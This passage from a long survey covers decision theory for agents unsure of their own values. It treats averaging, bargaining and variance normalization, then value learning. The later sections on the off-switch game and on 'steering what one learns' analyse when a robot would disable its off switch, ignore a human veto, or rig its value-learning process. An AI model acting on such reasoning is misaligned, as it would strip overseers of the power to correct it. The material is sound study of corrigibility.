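Step 3 is the strongest assumption, which Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax". Suppose the agent expects 6 units from a later response "left" and 4 from "right", but is unsure which one its rule will select. If the selection is no better than a coin toss, leaving the choice open is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5. Forcing "left" is worth 6, so the agent prefers to do that. Now suppose that "right" is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8, and that the rule will select it exactly when it is worth 8. Leaving the choice open is then worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 8 = 7, so the agent has good reason to trust its rule. Making the assumption rules out the first case but leaves open what would make an agent's reasoning as reliable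 as in the second.

Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent must estimate the value of its later action as well as if it already knew the action. An overestimate also satisfies the assumption. An agent that wrongly expects 12 from a choice between 6 and 4 will not interfere with that choice, so the theorem can explain why an agent trusts itself without showing that trust is deserved.

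The theorem also limits each self-modification to a single response. Demski and colleagues think a better proof could relax this, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently can't observe all the consequences in finite time, so it can't fully learn from experience whether such changes are good.

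## Weighing several hypotheses about one's own values

The agents in the preceding sections may be unsure about a digit of pi or about their own program, but they know what they want. The buyer of the wine ticket can't tell whether it cares more about enjoyment or about staying sober. Slepnev's third question is how such an agent should choose. Philosophers have mostly studied the related question of how to act when unsure what is morally right.

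### Not knowing what one wants and not knowing what is right

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She may be certain that she wants the meal and still be unsure whether she ought to give it up.

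The forum essay *Value uncertainty* deals with people who are unsure what they themselves value. It lists four overlapping things they may not know:

- **Their present values.** A student who puts off studying may enjoy stress, or may just give too little weight to the future.
- **Their values if they knew more.** Someone who avoids refried beans because of how they look might love them after one bite.
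- **Their future values**, which may change with age, company or hormones.
- **Their idealized values**, meaning those they would hold after long reflection, or the consistent set closest to their inconsistent ones.

The essay distinguishes all of these from value conflict. A woman who cares about both maximizing welfare and respecting rights absolutely may try to work out which value she "really" has, even though she has both. She can still use the rules below, weighting each value by how important it feels to her rather than how likely it is to be hers.

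Much of the work on moral uncertainty also applies to uncertainty about one's own values because the two problems have the same form. In both, the agent has some credence (degree of belief) in each of several candidate utility functions and has to make one choice. If every candidate ranks one option above another, the agent has good reason to prefer the higher-ranked option. If the stakes are very high according to one candidate, that seems to matter even when that candidate is not the most likely.

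Other arguments about moral uncertainty apply less well to uncertainty about one's own values. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, hold that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe. This view depends on the idea that morality binds even those who reasonably reject it, and it is harder to see why an undiscovered taste for refried beans should bind anyone in that way. People's choices, which an agent can observe as it goes along, are also much stronger evidence of what they want than of what is right.

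### Averaging, and why units matter

The simplest rule treats hypotheses about values like hypotheses about the weather. The agent works out how good an option is under each hypothesis and takes the average, weighted by credence:

V(a) = Σ credence(Hᵢ) × Uᵢ(a)

Suppose an agent has to choose between an exciting job and a safe one, and has a credence of 0.6 that it values adventure and 0.4 that it values security. If it values adventure, the exciting job has a utility of 1 and the safe job 0, and if it values security, these utilities are reversed. The exciting job therefore has the higher expected utility, 0.6 compared with 0.4.

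If the security hypothesis gives the safe job a 2 instead of a 1, the safe job's average becomes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is higher than the other job's 0.6. But the hypothesis is still the same, because it only implied that the safe job is better. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares utility to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit represent equally well. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, gives an equally good description of the same preferences.

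Within one hypothesis, these changes are harmless because they affect every option alike. Adding a constant is also harmless across hypotheses, since it raises every option's average by the same amount. But multiplying changes how much one hypothesis counts against the others. The rule therefore needs a common unit for comparing the gap between the jobs under one hypothesis with the gap under the other.

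A realistic case looks much the same. In Makins (2025), *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, a lottery winner wonders whether to give money to a malaria charity or to close family:

| | Impartial view (credence 0.4) | Family view (credence 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The charity wins easily. But if we divide the impartial view's numbers by 100, which leaves its preferences unchanged, the family wins by about 36 to 28.

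Makins distinguishes two sources of the difficulty in comparing value across theories. First, two theories may disagree about what kind of thing has value, so neither provides a way to convert between their units. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of a theory on which only happiness matters and another on which only virtue does, and compares averaging them to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Second, even theories that agree on what has value may lack a common scale. Two versions of the view that health benefits count for more when they go to worse-off people may differ only in how much more, yet neither version fixes its scale relative to the other's.

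The wine bet measures everything against the ticket's price of 1 unit, which avoids this difficulty only if the price matters equally under both hypotheses. The earlier calculation assumed that it does, and buying was worth 1 under the enjoyment hypothesis and −3 under the sobriety hypothesis. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the agent refuses. If the price matters only a quarter as much under the sobriety hypothesis, the −3 becomes −0.75, the average becomes 0.3, and the agent buys.

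### Acting on the likeliest hypothesis

An agent can avoid the comparison by acting only on the hypothesis it finds most probable. Philosophers call this rule "My Favorite Theory" when it is applied to moral theories. It needs no common unit, and it prevents a far-fetched hypothesis from determining the decision just because it implies enormous stakes. With the credences above, the agent takes the exciting job regardless of how the utilities are scaled.

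The trouble with acting on the likeliest hypothesis is that the choice depends on how finely one divides the hypotheses. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.6 to valuing adventure and 0.4 to valuing security, so it chooses an exciting job over a safe one. It then notices that "adventure" could mean a love of travel or a love of risk, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Security is now the likeliest single hypothesis, so the agent switches to the safe job, even though the exciting job is better under both of the others and its credence that the exciting job is better is still 0.6.

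A related rule, "My Favorite Option", avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be best. The exciting job is best with probability 0.6 whether or not the agent divides the adventure hypothesis. But this rule also ignores stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a person who is 60 percent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 percent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. If they only slightly prefer the taste of meat, giving it up seems sensible, yet both rules favor eating it. MacAskill and Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, reject both rules and argue that the size of the stakes should count along with the probabilities.

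### Looking for a common unit

For moral theories, the averaging rule is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the default whenever the average is well defined. It has the advantage of treating uncertainty about values like any other kind. As Makins points out, we don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, and people wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash.

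The rule's defenders have to find the unit, and *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys their attempts. Jacob Ross looks for two outcomes whose difference in value isn't in dispute and uses that difference as the unit. Christian Tarsney uses a value that the theories share. Two theories may agree about the value of pleasure, for example, even if only one of them also values beauty. Andrew Sepielli looks for three outcomes where the theories agree on the ratio of one gap to the other, then treats each gap as the same size in every theory. William MacAskill suggests that choiceworthiness may be like electric charge. Its units are arbitrary, but objects really have more or less of it, so one can compare any two of them.

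Shared values are probably easier to find within one person than between moral theories. Someone who is unsure about wine still has plenty of settled preferences about money, sleep and friends. But it can matter which of these the agent uses as the common unit. If an hour's sleep is worth two tickets under the enjoyment hypothesis and four under the sobriety hypothesis, the sobriety hypothesis counts for twice as much when the unit is tickets as when it is sleep. The agent then has to decide whether a ticket or an hour's sleep has the same value under both hypotheses.

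Some hypotheses about one's values don't measure how much better one option is than another. Makins mentions the Ten Commandments, which forbid coveting and require keeping the Sabbath but don't rank the two, let alone measure the difference between them. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* casts doubt on whether many theories that only rank options are credible. Such a theory could hold that giving $4,999 to a malaria charity is worse than giving $5,000, and that bombing a school is worse than either, but not that the bombing is worse by a larger amount. The paper proposes giving each option a range of values instead of a single number, just as Chile's latitude is accurately given as a range. If a theory only ranks options, though, the ranges have no limits, and the resulting decision rules allow almost anything.

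Even with a common unit, a very improbable hypothesis can dominate the average. In an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a woman is almost certain that insects can't suffer, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them, more than a billion for every person. The possible suffering is so great that she devotes nearly all her time and money to helping insects, even though she is almost certain this work is worthless. This "swamping", or fanaticism, results from taking stakes into account, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake. Infinite stakes cause a different problem, because an option with infinite value under one hypothesis and infinite disvalue under another has no average.

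A more basic problem is that expected choiceworthiness may be undefined. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) presents impossibility results that imply this under very weak assumptions about what a moral theory is. They also imply that any rule for acting under moral uncertainty is pathological in some cases, so abandoning the average would not fully solve the problem.

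### Normalizing by variance

If the hypotheses don't supply a common unit, the agent can impose one. Variance normalization rescales each hypothesis so that its utilities are equally spread out, and then takes the average:

1. List the options and each hypothesis's utilities for them.
2. Divide each hypothesis's utilities by their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.
3. Average the results by credence and take the option with the highest average.

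Writing 2 instead of 1 for the safe job now has no effect, because the standard deviation doubles too. No hypothesis gains influence just from having larger numbers. Stakes still matter to some extent, since a hypothesis has more influence on the choice between two options when the gap between them is large relative to its own standard deviation.

With only two options, however, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between them the same size under every hypothesis, so the rule picks the option that is more likely to be better. For the meat-eater choosing between eating meat and refusing it, the rule gives the same answer as My Favorite Option.

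The rule also depends on which options are on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Three good applications arrive, followed by a terrible one that proposes to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals in the hope of learning about migraines. With a credence of one half in each version, the normalized averages are:

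| Proposal | All species | Humans only | Average without the rat study | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 2.34 | **1.23** |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | **2.84** | 1.21 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | | −0.88 |

The rat study has no chance of winning, but including it greatly widens the spread of the all-species numbers. The differences between the other three proposals then count for much less under that theory, so the grant moves from the disease program to the cash transfers.

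One remedy is to measure the spread only over serious contenders, which excludes the rat study. An option is left out if another is at least as good according to every theory and better according to at least one. Adding another serious contender can still change the result, which is awkward if the agent is supposed to be weighing the theories themselves and not the applications it has that day.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

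Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that an agent imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and do whatever the delegates would agree on. The suggestion leaves open how the delegates would behave. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining part precise with a standard solution by the mathematician John Nash. For each hypothesis i, let dᵢ be its utility if there is no agreement. The agent then chooses the option, or lottery between options, that maximizes

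(U₁ − d₁)^c₁ × (U₂ − d₂)^c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the credences.

Doubling the utilities of the security hypothesis multiplies this product by the same number for every option, so the best option stays the same. Splitting the adventure hypothesis into travel and risk makes no difference either, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. The method therefore avoids the unit problem of averaging and the splitting problem of My Favorite Theory.

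Suppose the utility under each hypothesis is 0 if there is no agreement. If only the exciting job and the safe one are available, the product is largest for a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the exciting job. If there is also a third job, with a utility of 0.7 under both hypotheses, the product is 0.7 for that job and about 0.51 for the lottery. The agent therefore takes the third job as a compromise, and would do so for any credence in adventure between 0.3 and 0.7.

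Treating hypotheses as negotiators requires choosing a fallback outcome in case they reach no agreement, since, unlike real negotiators, they have no existing situation to return to. The fallback could be the worst available outcome for each hypothesis, the outcome of doing nothing, or a lottery in which a randomly chosen hypothesis dictates the decision. The result can depend heavily on which fallback is used. Suppose the agent is 99 percent confident that it values adventure, but the absence of agreement counts as −200 under that hypothesis and 0 under the other. The formula then selects the safe job with certainty, because failing to agree is so much worse under the adventure hypothesis. Bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging, but it is still vulnerable.

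Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the method's dependence on how one divides up decisions more troubling. Their example is Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilities, with utilitarianism first, are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
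|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny considers both choices together, bargaining leads her to let the two people die and fund work on extinction risk, which is nearly the best result on either theory. If she considers them one at a time, it leads her to toss a coin for each, even for the choice of whether to kill someone. Nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once, so a usable rule should lead to much the same choices either way. Averaging does this if the units stay fixed from one decision to the next, but not if she normalizes by variance afresh for each decision.

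The method's tendency to compromise is also less appealing than it first seems. Suppose James is unsure whether money does more good fighting poverty or helping animals. Many people in his position want to divide their donations. The formula can recommend this even when each pound given to a cause does as much good as the one before, whereas averaging would send everything to one cause unless the two tied. But the formula rates a 60/40 division exactly as highly as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of sending the whole sum to one cause and a 40 percent chance of sending it to the other. People who like dividing their donations would probably be less happy with the gamble. For this reason and because of cases like Jenny's, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer averaging with a structural unit, such as one based on variance.

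Other versions give each theory a budget. Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*, divides the agent's resources among representatives of the theories in proportion to the agent's credence in each, and the representatives then bargain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between two theories that disagree only about charities, and a proposal to give 60 percent of the donation to global health. Neither theory favors a gamble over a certain donation of the same average size, so neither gives the donor a reason to replace the split with a lottery. Budgets work better for dividing money and time than for choices such as which job to take or whether to kill someone.

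### Credences about value itself

Jennifer Carr, whose work on modesty appeared earlier, proposed in 2020 that the agent stop assigning credences to whole theories. It should instead assign them directly to hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option really is. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* sets out the proposal, the value of an option a is

Σ credence(the true choiceworthiness of a is λ) × λ

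where λ ranges over the possible amounts. Someone who is unsure how tall a mountain is can average the possible heights without first converting one theory of mountains into the units of another, because every guess is a guess about the same quantity. An agent unsure how much it values a glass of wine can reason similarly. It asks how many units the wine is really worth to it, and it need not have a complete rival account of its values for each answer. The approach therefore seems especially natural for personal values.

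But the agent still needs a basis for its credences. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the safe job is better. As in the first example, the right choice depends on whether the safe job would be better by 1 or by 2. Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that Carr's method does not remove the need to justify such comparisons, because the problem was never specific to theories. Aboodi does think the method can be made to work. Carr's proposal seems to show that the question "how much better?" has a meaning, but not how to answer it.

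### The agent's own preferences

Makins attributes several of these difficulties to philosophers leaving out what the person wants. Decision theory is normally about how people should pursue their own ends, but when philosophers apply it to moral uncertainty, they use the values that each moral theory assigns instead. The lottery winner's average includes the impartial view's 1,000 and the family view's 60, but not how much the winner cares about being impartial or loyal.

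Defenders of the averaging rule reply that the rule is meant for morally conscientious people, whose preferences match whichever theory they are considering. Makins thinks this is too simple. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman disagree about whether moral commitments are part of a person's preferences or compete with them, but both accept that people compromise between morality and self-interest before they act.

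Under the proposed remedy, the agent supposes that each theory in turn is true and asks itself how strongly it wants the option on that supposition. It doesn't use the theory's own valuation. All the answers then describe one person's desires. A theory like the Ten Commandments doesn't have to supply numbers, and a theory that assigns enormous values has a large effect only if the person would care enormously about acting on it. Makins argues that this avoids all three problems of limited scope, comparison and swamping.

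This proposal is attractive for moral uncertainty, although desires under different suppositions may not share a scale any more than theories do. It helps much less with uncertainty about one's own values. An agent that can't tell whether it cares more about enjoyment or sobriety can't settle the matter by consulting its desires, because its desires are what it is unsure about.

### Values that change

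Someone may know exactly what they value today and still have several sets of values to consider, because they expect their values to change. Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values self-direction enough that police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her with her current values.

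Suppose Aneri is choosing between a job in conservation, which would leave her values unchanged, and one in the police, which would change them. By her present values, conservation has a utility of 10 and police work 4. By the values she would acquire in the police, police work has a utility of 11. She should choose conservation if only her present values count (10 to 4), but police work if only the values she would have on the job count (11 to 10). Pettigrew defends using a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. If her later values have weight w and her present values 1 − w, police work is worth 4 + 7w, so she should join the police only if w is above 6/7.

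The weight w measures how much Aneri's later self should count. It is not a credence, since she may be certain how she would change. Blandine must likewise decide how much her past self should count. She wanted for years to be a musician, but by the time friends invite her to join a band, she cares only about physics. A credence can be more or less accurate, but it is less clear what would make one weight for a past self better than another.

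We still need a common unit. If we say that police work would suit the later Aneri slightly better than conservation suits the present one, we are comparing the utilities of two selves, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons make sense. It may help that the same person makes both judgments and can remember or anticipate the other set of values. But someone who has come to love conformity may misremember how much she once minded it.

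### Doubts about the rule itself

An agent may be unsure which of these rules is correct. In the wine bet with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the averaging rule recommends refusing and My Favorite Theory recommends buying. An agent that finds both rules plausible seems to need a third rule to choose between them, and it may be unsure about that rule too. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should you look before you leap* calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem". If an adviser recommends one rule for handling doubt and another for handling doubt about the first, the two may conflict, and one can ask which to follow.

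Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, turns the regress into an argument about agents that can do any amount of reasoning at no cost but aren't certain which principles are right:

1. A choice is rational only if some correct rule permits it and that rule applies to the agent.
2. Suppose that a rule never applies to an agent that gives some credence to a conflicting rule, unless a higher rule covers that doubt.
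3. A reasonable agent has at least a little doubt of this kind at every level.
4. Then no rule ever applies, and no choice is ever rational.
5. But such agents can sometimes choose rationally, so the supposition is false. At least one rule must apply even to agents that doubt it.

The third step may be too strong, because going up the levels sometimes reduces the disagreement. Suppose an option is worth 0 or 12 with equal probability. An agent is evenly divided between the averaging rule, which values the option at 6, and a cautious rule, which takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case and values it at 3. The agent then applies both rules to its uncertainty between 6 and 3, and gets 4.5 and 3.75. Another round gives about 4.13 and 3.94. The values converge to 4, so the agent can act without settling which rule is correct.

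Tarsney accepts that such convergence is possible but thinks it requires strong assumptions. All the rules must use the same scale, and each must give a result strictly between the highest and lowest values it considers. A rule that always takes the worst case fails the second condition. If the agent gives that rule a credence of only 1 percent and the averaging rule the rest, the option's value starts at 6 by the averaging rule, falls to 5.94, then to about 5.88, and eventually shrinks to 0, so the worst-case rule ends up determining it.

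Sepielli has suggested that agents can sometimes act on a rule without considering alternatives. A guitarist who wouldn't bet her life on the names of the strings can still play a chord without hesitation, because her doubt isn't conscious. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act but leaves open whether acting on an unexamined rule is reckless.

Tarsney would stop the regress after one step. He thinks an agent should maximize expected choiceworthiness even if it doubts that this is the right rule. On his view, what it is rational to do depends on the agent's beliefs about what matters but not on its beliefs about rationality. Harman and Weatherson would stop sooner and have the agent follow the true moral theory whatever it believes. On their view, if eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for a person, that person ought to eat it even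 after seeing compelling arguments that it is a serious wrong. Tarsney finds this hard to accept, and thinks rationality consists in responding well to one's beliefs about what reasons one has.

This gives a principled place to stop, but the remaining rule needs a common unit. Tarsney adopts MacAskill's view that different theories give different descriptions of a single scale of choiceworthiness. If there is no such scale, or if an agent's possible values don't share one, Tarsney's rule may apply to the agent without determining which option the agent should take.

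## Acting while one's values are still being learned

Under the averaging rule, a ticket buyer with a credence of 0.6 in valuing enjoyment and 0.4 in valuing sobriety refuses the wine ticket. Suppose the buyer can first find out which it values, perhaps by drinking a glass of wine and seeing the next day how it feels about having done so. It will then buy the ticket and gain 1 if it values enjoyment, or refuse and gain 0 if it values sobriety. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so finding out is worthwhile if the buyer loses less than 0.6 by doing so.

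### Evidence about what to want

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a design for agents that plan in this way, which he called value learners. A value learner starts with a probability for each of several utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. It takes the action a that maximizes

Σ P(w | a) × Σ P(u is correct | w) × u(w)

The first sum is over possible futures w, each of which includes everything the agent will have observed. The second is over the utility functions u. So the agent judges each future using the evidence about its values that it would have in that future. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone bringing someone a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the person is at work or at home, and the drone updates when it learns where they are.

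An easy mistake is to have the agent judge its later actions by its current values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that assigns 50% probability to each of two hypotheses, that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 unit if the matching hypothesis is true. It can also ask its programmers which hypothesis is true, and will act on the answer.

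If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which have an expected value of ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake a cake it knows is worth 1 or cause three deaths it knows are worth 3, for an average of 2, so a value learner asks. But an agent that applies its present credences to both outcomes values the cake at ½ and the deaths at 1.5. It therefore values asking at only 1, the average of the two, and doesn't ask.

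An agent can also learn about its values by thinking about its options in more detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes a tree specialist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first, each thinks that sharing it would be no better than fighting over it. On reflection, the tree specialist realizes that the seeds are the part that matters, and the baker realizes the same about the rind, so both can get what they want if the specialist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind.

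They prove that this kind of reflection has positive expected value, not counting the resources it uses, if two conditions hold. The agent must be unsure what it will conclude, and its present valuation of an act must equal the average valuation it expects to have later. Suppose an agent values sharing at 5, the average of two ways of sharing that it will find on reflection to be worth 8 and 2. Sharing without reflecting gets it 5 on average, but after reflection it can choose the way worth 8. The theorem extends I. J. Good's result that information about the world never lowers expected utility when obtaining it uses no resources.

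### What a veto is worth

Another person may be the best source of evidence about what an agent should do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching the robot off has a utility of 0.

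Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person, who knows which. Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2. If the robot waits, the person allows the act only when it is good, so waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Waiting is worth 3 more because the person's veto prevents an expected loss of ½ × 6 = 3.

If the person vetoes exactly the bad acts, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Waiting has this advantage only because the veto is evidence about the act. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the act's value, waiting would be worth half the act's expected value, ½ × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

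People make mistakes, and mistakes make a veto less informative. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth

½ × (1 − q) × 10 − ½ × q × 6 = 5 − 8q

This is more than 2 only if q is below 3/8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the person makes fewer errors when more is at stake. The person allows an act worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means less reliable choices. In this example, waiting is worth about 3.7 if β is 5 but 1.8 if β is 20, so the robot acts at once in the second case.

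The robot's own confidence also matters. The next table shows what happens as it becomes surer that the act is good:

| Probability that the act is worth +10 | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 8 | 7.08 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 8.04 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With a person who errs 10 percent of the time, the robot stops waiting once its confidence passes about 84 percent. This can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the probabilities in the table are the robot's own estimates, so a wrongly confident robot will ignore the veto when it most needs it. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty would make it wait more often, but would also make it less useful because it would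 make poor use of what it knows.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version of the result in which the robot learns the person's utility from stated preferences. When the person is less than fully rational, the robot will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that utility instead of relying on a single best estimate.

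Benavoli and colleagues also find a problem when people can't compare two options, which often happens when they are unsure of their own values. If they have to choose anyway, they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. A robot will interpret this as irrationality and have less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to allow for incomparable options.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain robot might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn the person's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the veto is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

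Even a perfectly rational person may know too little to use a veto well. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants an assistant to run some code that deletes files. Only the person knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

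| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best joint plan, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time. Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more makes the assistant defer less often in some cases.

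### Steering what one learns

An agent whose values depend on an answer has a reason to prefer one answer over another. Suppose Armstrong's agent can predict that its programmers would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at one half, so three deaths are still worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it judges each future by the values it would have there. If cakes were the easier option, it would try hard to get the answer "cake".

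Armstrong's remedy is a condition called "conservation of expected ethics". For every action, the agent's expected credence in each utility function after acting must equal its current credence. An agent that knows it would be told "cake" must already be certain of the cake hypothesis, so it gains nothing by staying silent. The condition closely resembles London and Mohseni's condition on reflection.

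The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easy before it acts. With even credences about which is right, it would make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 1.5. If it learns that its programmers would answer "the harder one is right", it prefers not to ask, because asking would lead it to make one of the harder thing, worth only 1. Its average credence in cakes would be one half whether or not it asks, which satisfies the simple condition. But *if cakes are easy*, asking would lower that credence from one half to 0, which the stricter condition rules out.

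*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties a learning process should have. It is *unriggable* if the agent's choices can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world that the agent doesn't control determine what it learns. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not the other way round.

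In their example, a child will adopt whichever career one parent recommends. Someone who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for being one, and someone who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for being one.

| What the child believes about the parents' answers | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They will agree, on either career with equal probability | Yes | Yes |
| Each will name either career with equal probability, independently | Yes | No |
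| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

In the last case, the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her meant losing 1 unit whatever its goal turned out to be, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Asking its father would then be better by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of guaranteed sacrifice.

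An agent can still have reason to manipulate an unriggable learning process. In a chess example, a coin toss decides which color the agent will play, and by default the agent will want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. The process is unriggable because the agent remains equally likely to favor white or black. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

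Armstrong and colleagues propose making an agent's goal depend on what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximize the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on.

They tested a version of this in a small simulated world. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary learner never asked them and immediately pursued the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9, but got −0.1 when scored by the answer the parents would have given. An agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say under a fixed default policy became a doctor at once and got 0.9.

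This approach requires the designers to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" exactly before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Their conditions are therefore hard to combine with ordinary human correction.

Armstrong's earlier paper instead proposes compensating the agent for each change of values, so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose by the change. The agent then has no reason to resist new values, but it also has no reason to encourage them or seek them out. It will also sacrifice anything its later self will care about for a tiny gain as judged by its present values.

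A person's values may also change because of what the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) measures this influence by comparing the person's values with how they would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Under the paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy for that objective changes how their values develop. This covers good advice as well as manipulation, so the definition doesn't determine whether the influence is acceptable.

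### Values defined by an unfinished computation

An agent can sometimes learn about its values by doing mathematics. Suppose its values are defined as whatever its maker would want after a thousand years of reflection, and a program describes that reflection exactly. Whether the program outputs "enjoyment" or "sobriety" is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi. Nesov has compared logical uncertainty to value uncertainty because answering a mathematical question can reveal the agent's utility function.

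A logical inductor could then supply the agent's credences about its values. If a share in "the program outputs 'enjoyment'" costs 60 cents, the agent has a credence of 0.6 in valuing enjoyment. In the long run, the inductor's current prices match its expected later prices. This is close to what Armstrong's condition requires, but the prices aren't guaranteed to match when the agent has to act.

Defining values by a computation seems to protect well against steering, because the agent can't change what a fixed program outputs. It might still gain some influence if the program simulates a world in which the agent acts. But the definition has to be right. While the agent is unsure of the output, a person's veto is useful evidence. Once it has finished the computation, it is like the robot in the last row of the off-switch table and has no reason to listen to someone who might err. If the maker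 described the reflection badly, the agent will be certain of the wrong values.

Nesov saw a further problem for updateless decision theory (UDT). Learning a mathematical fact, unlike seeing how a coin landed, can change the value of the agent's whole strategy, including the parts for situations the agent isn't in. Before the agent finishes a computation, it can predict how it would value its strategy after each possible result, but these valuations may conflict. Nesov did not know how to balance them.

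### Fixing the weights early

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a practical case with the same structure as the paperclip and staple problem. Two people are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They don't yet know how capable it will be or how efficiently it could pursue each person's goals, and some of this uncertainty is mathematical. They could fix a weighted average of their utility functions now, or they could give the AI both utility functions and have it work out the weights later using a formal bargaining rule.

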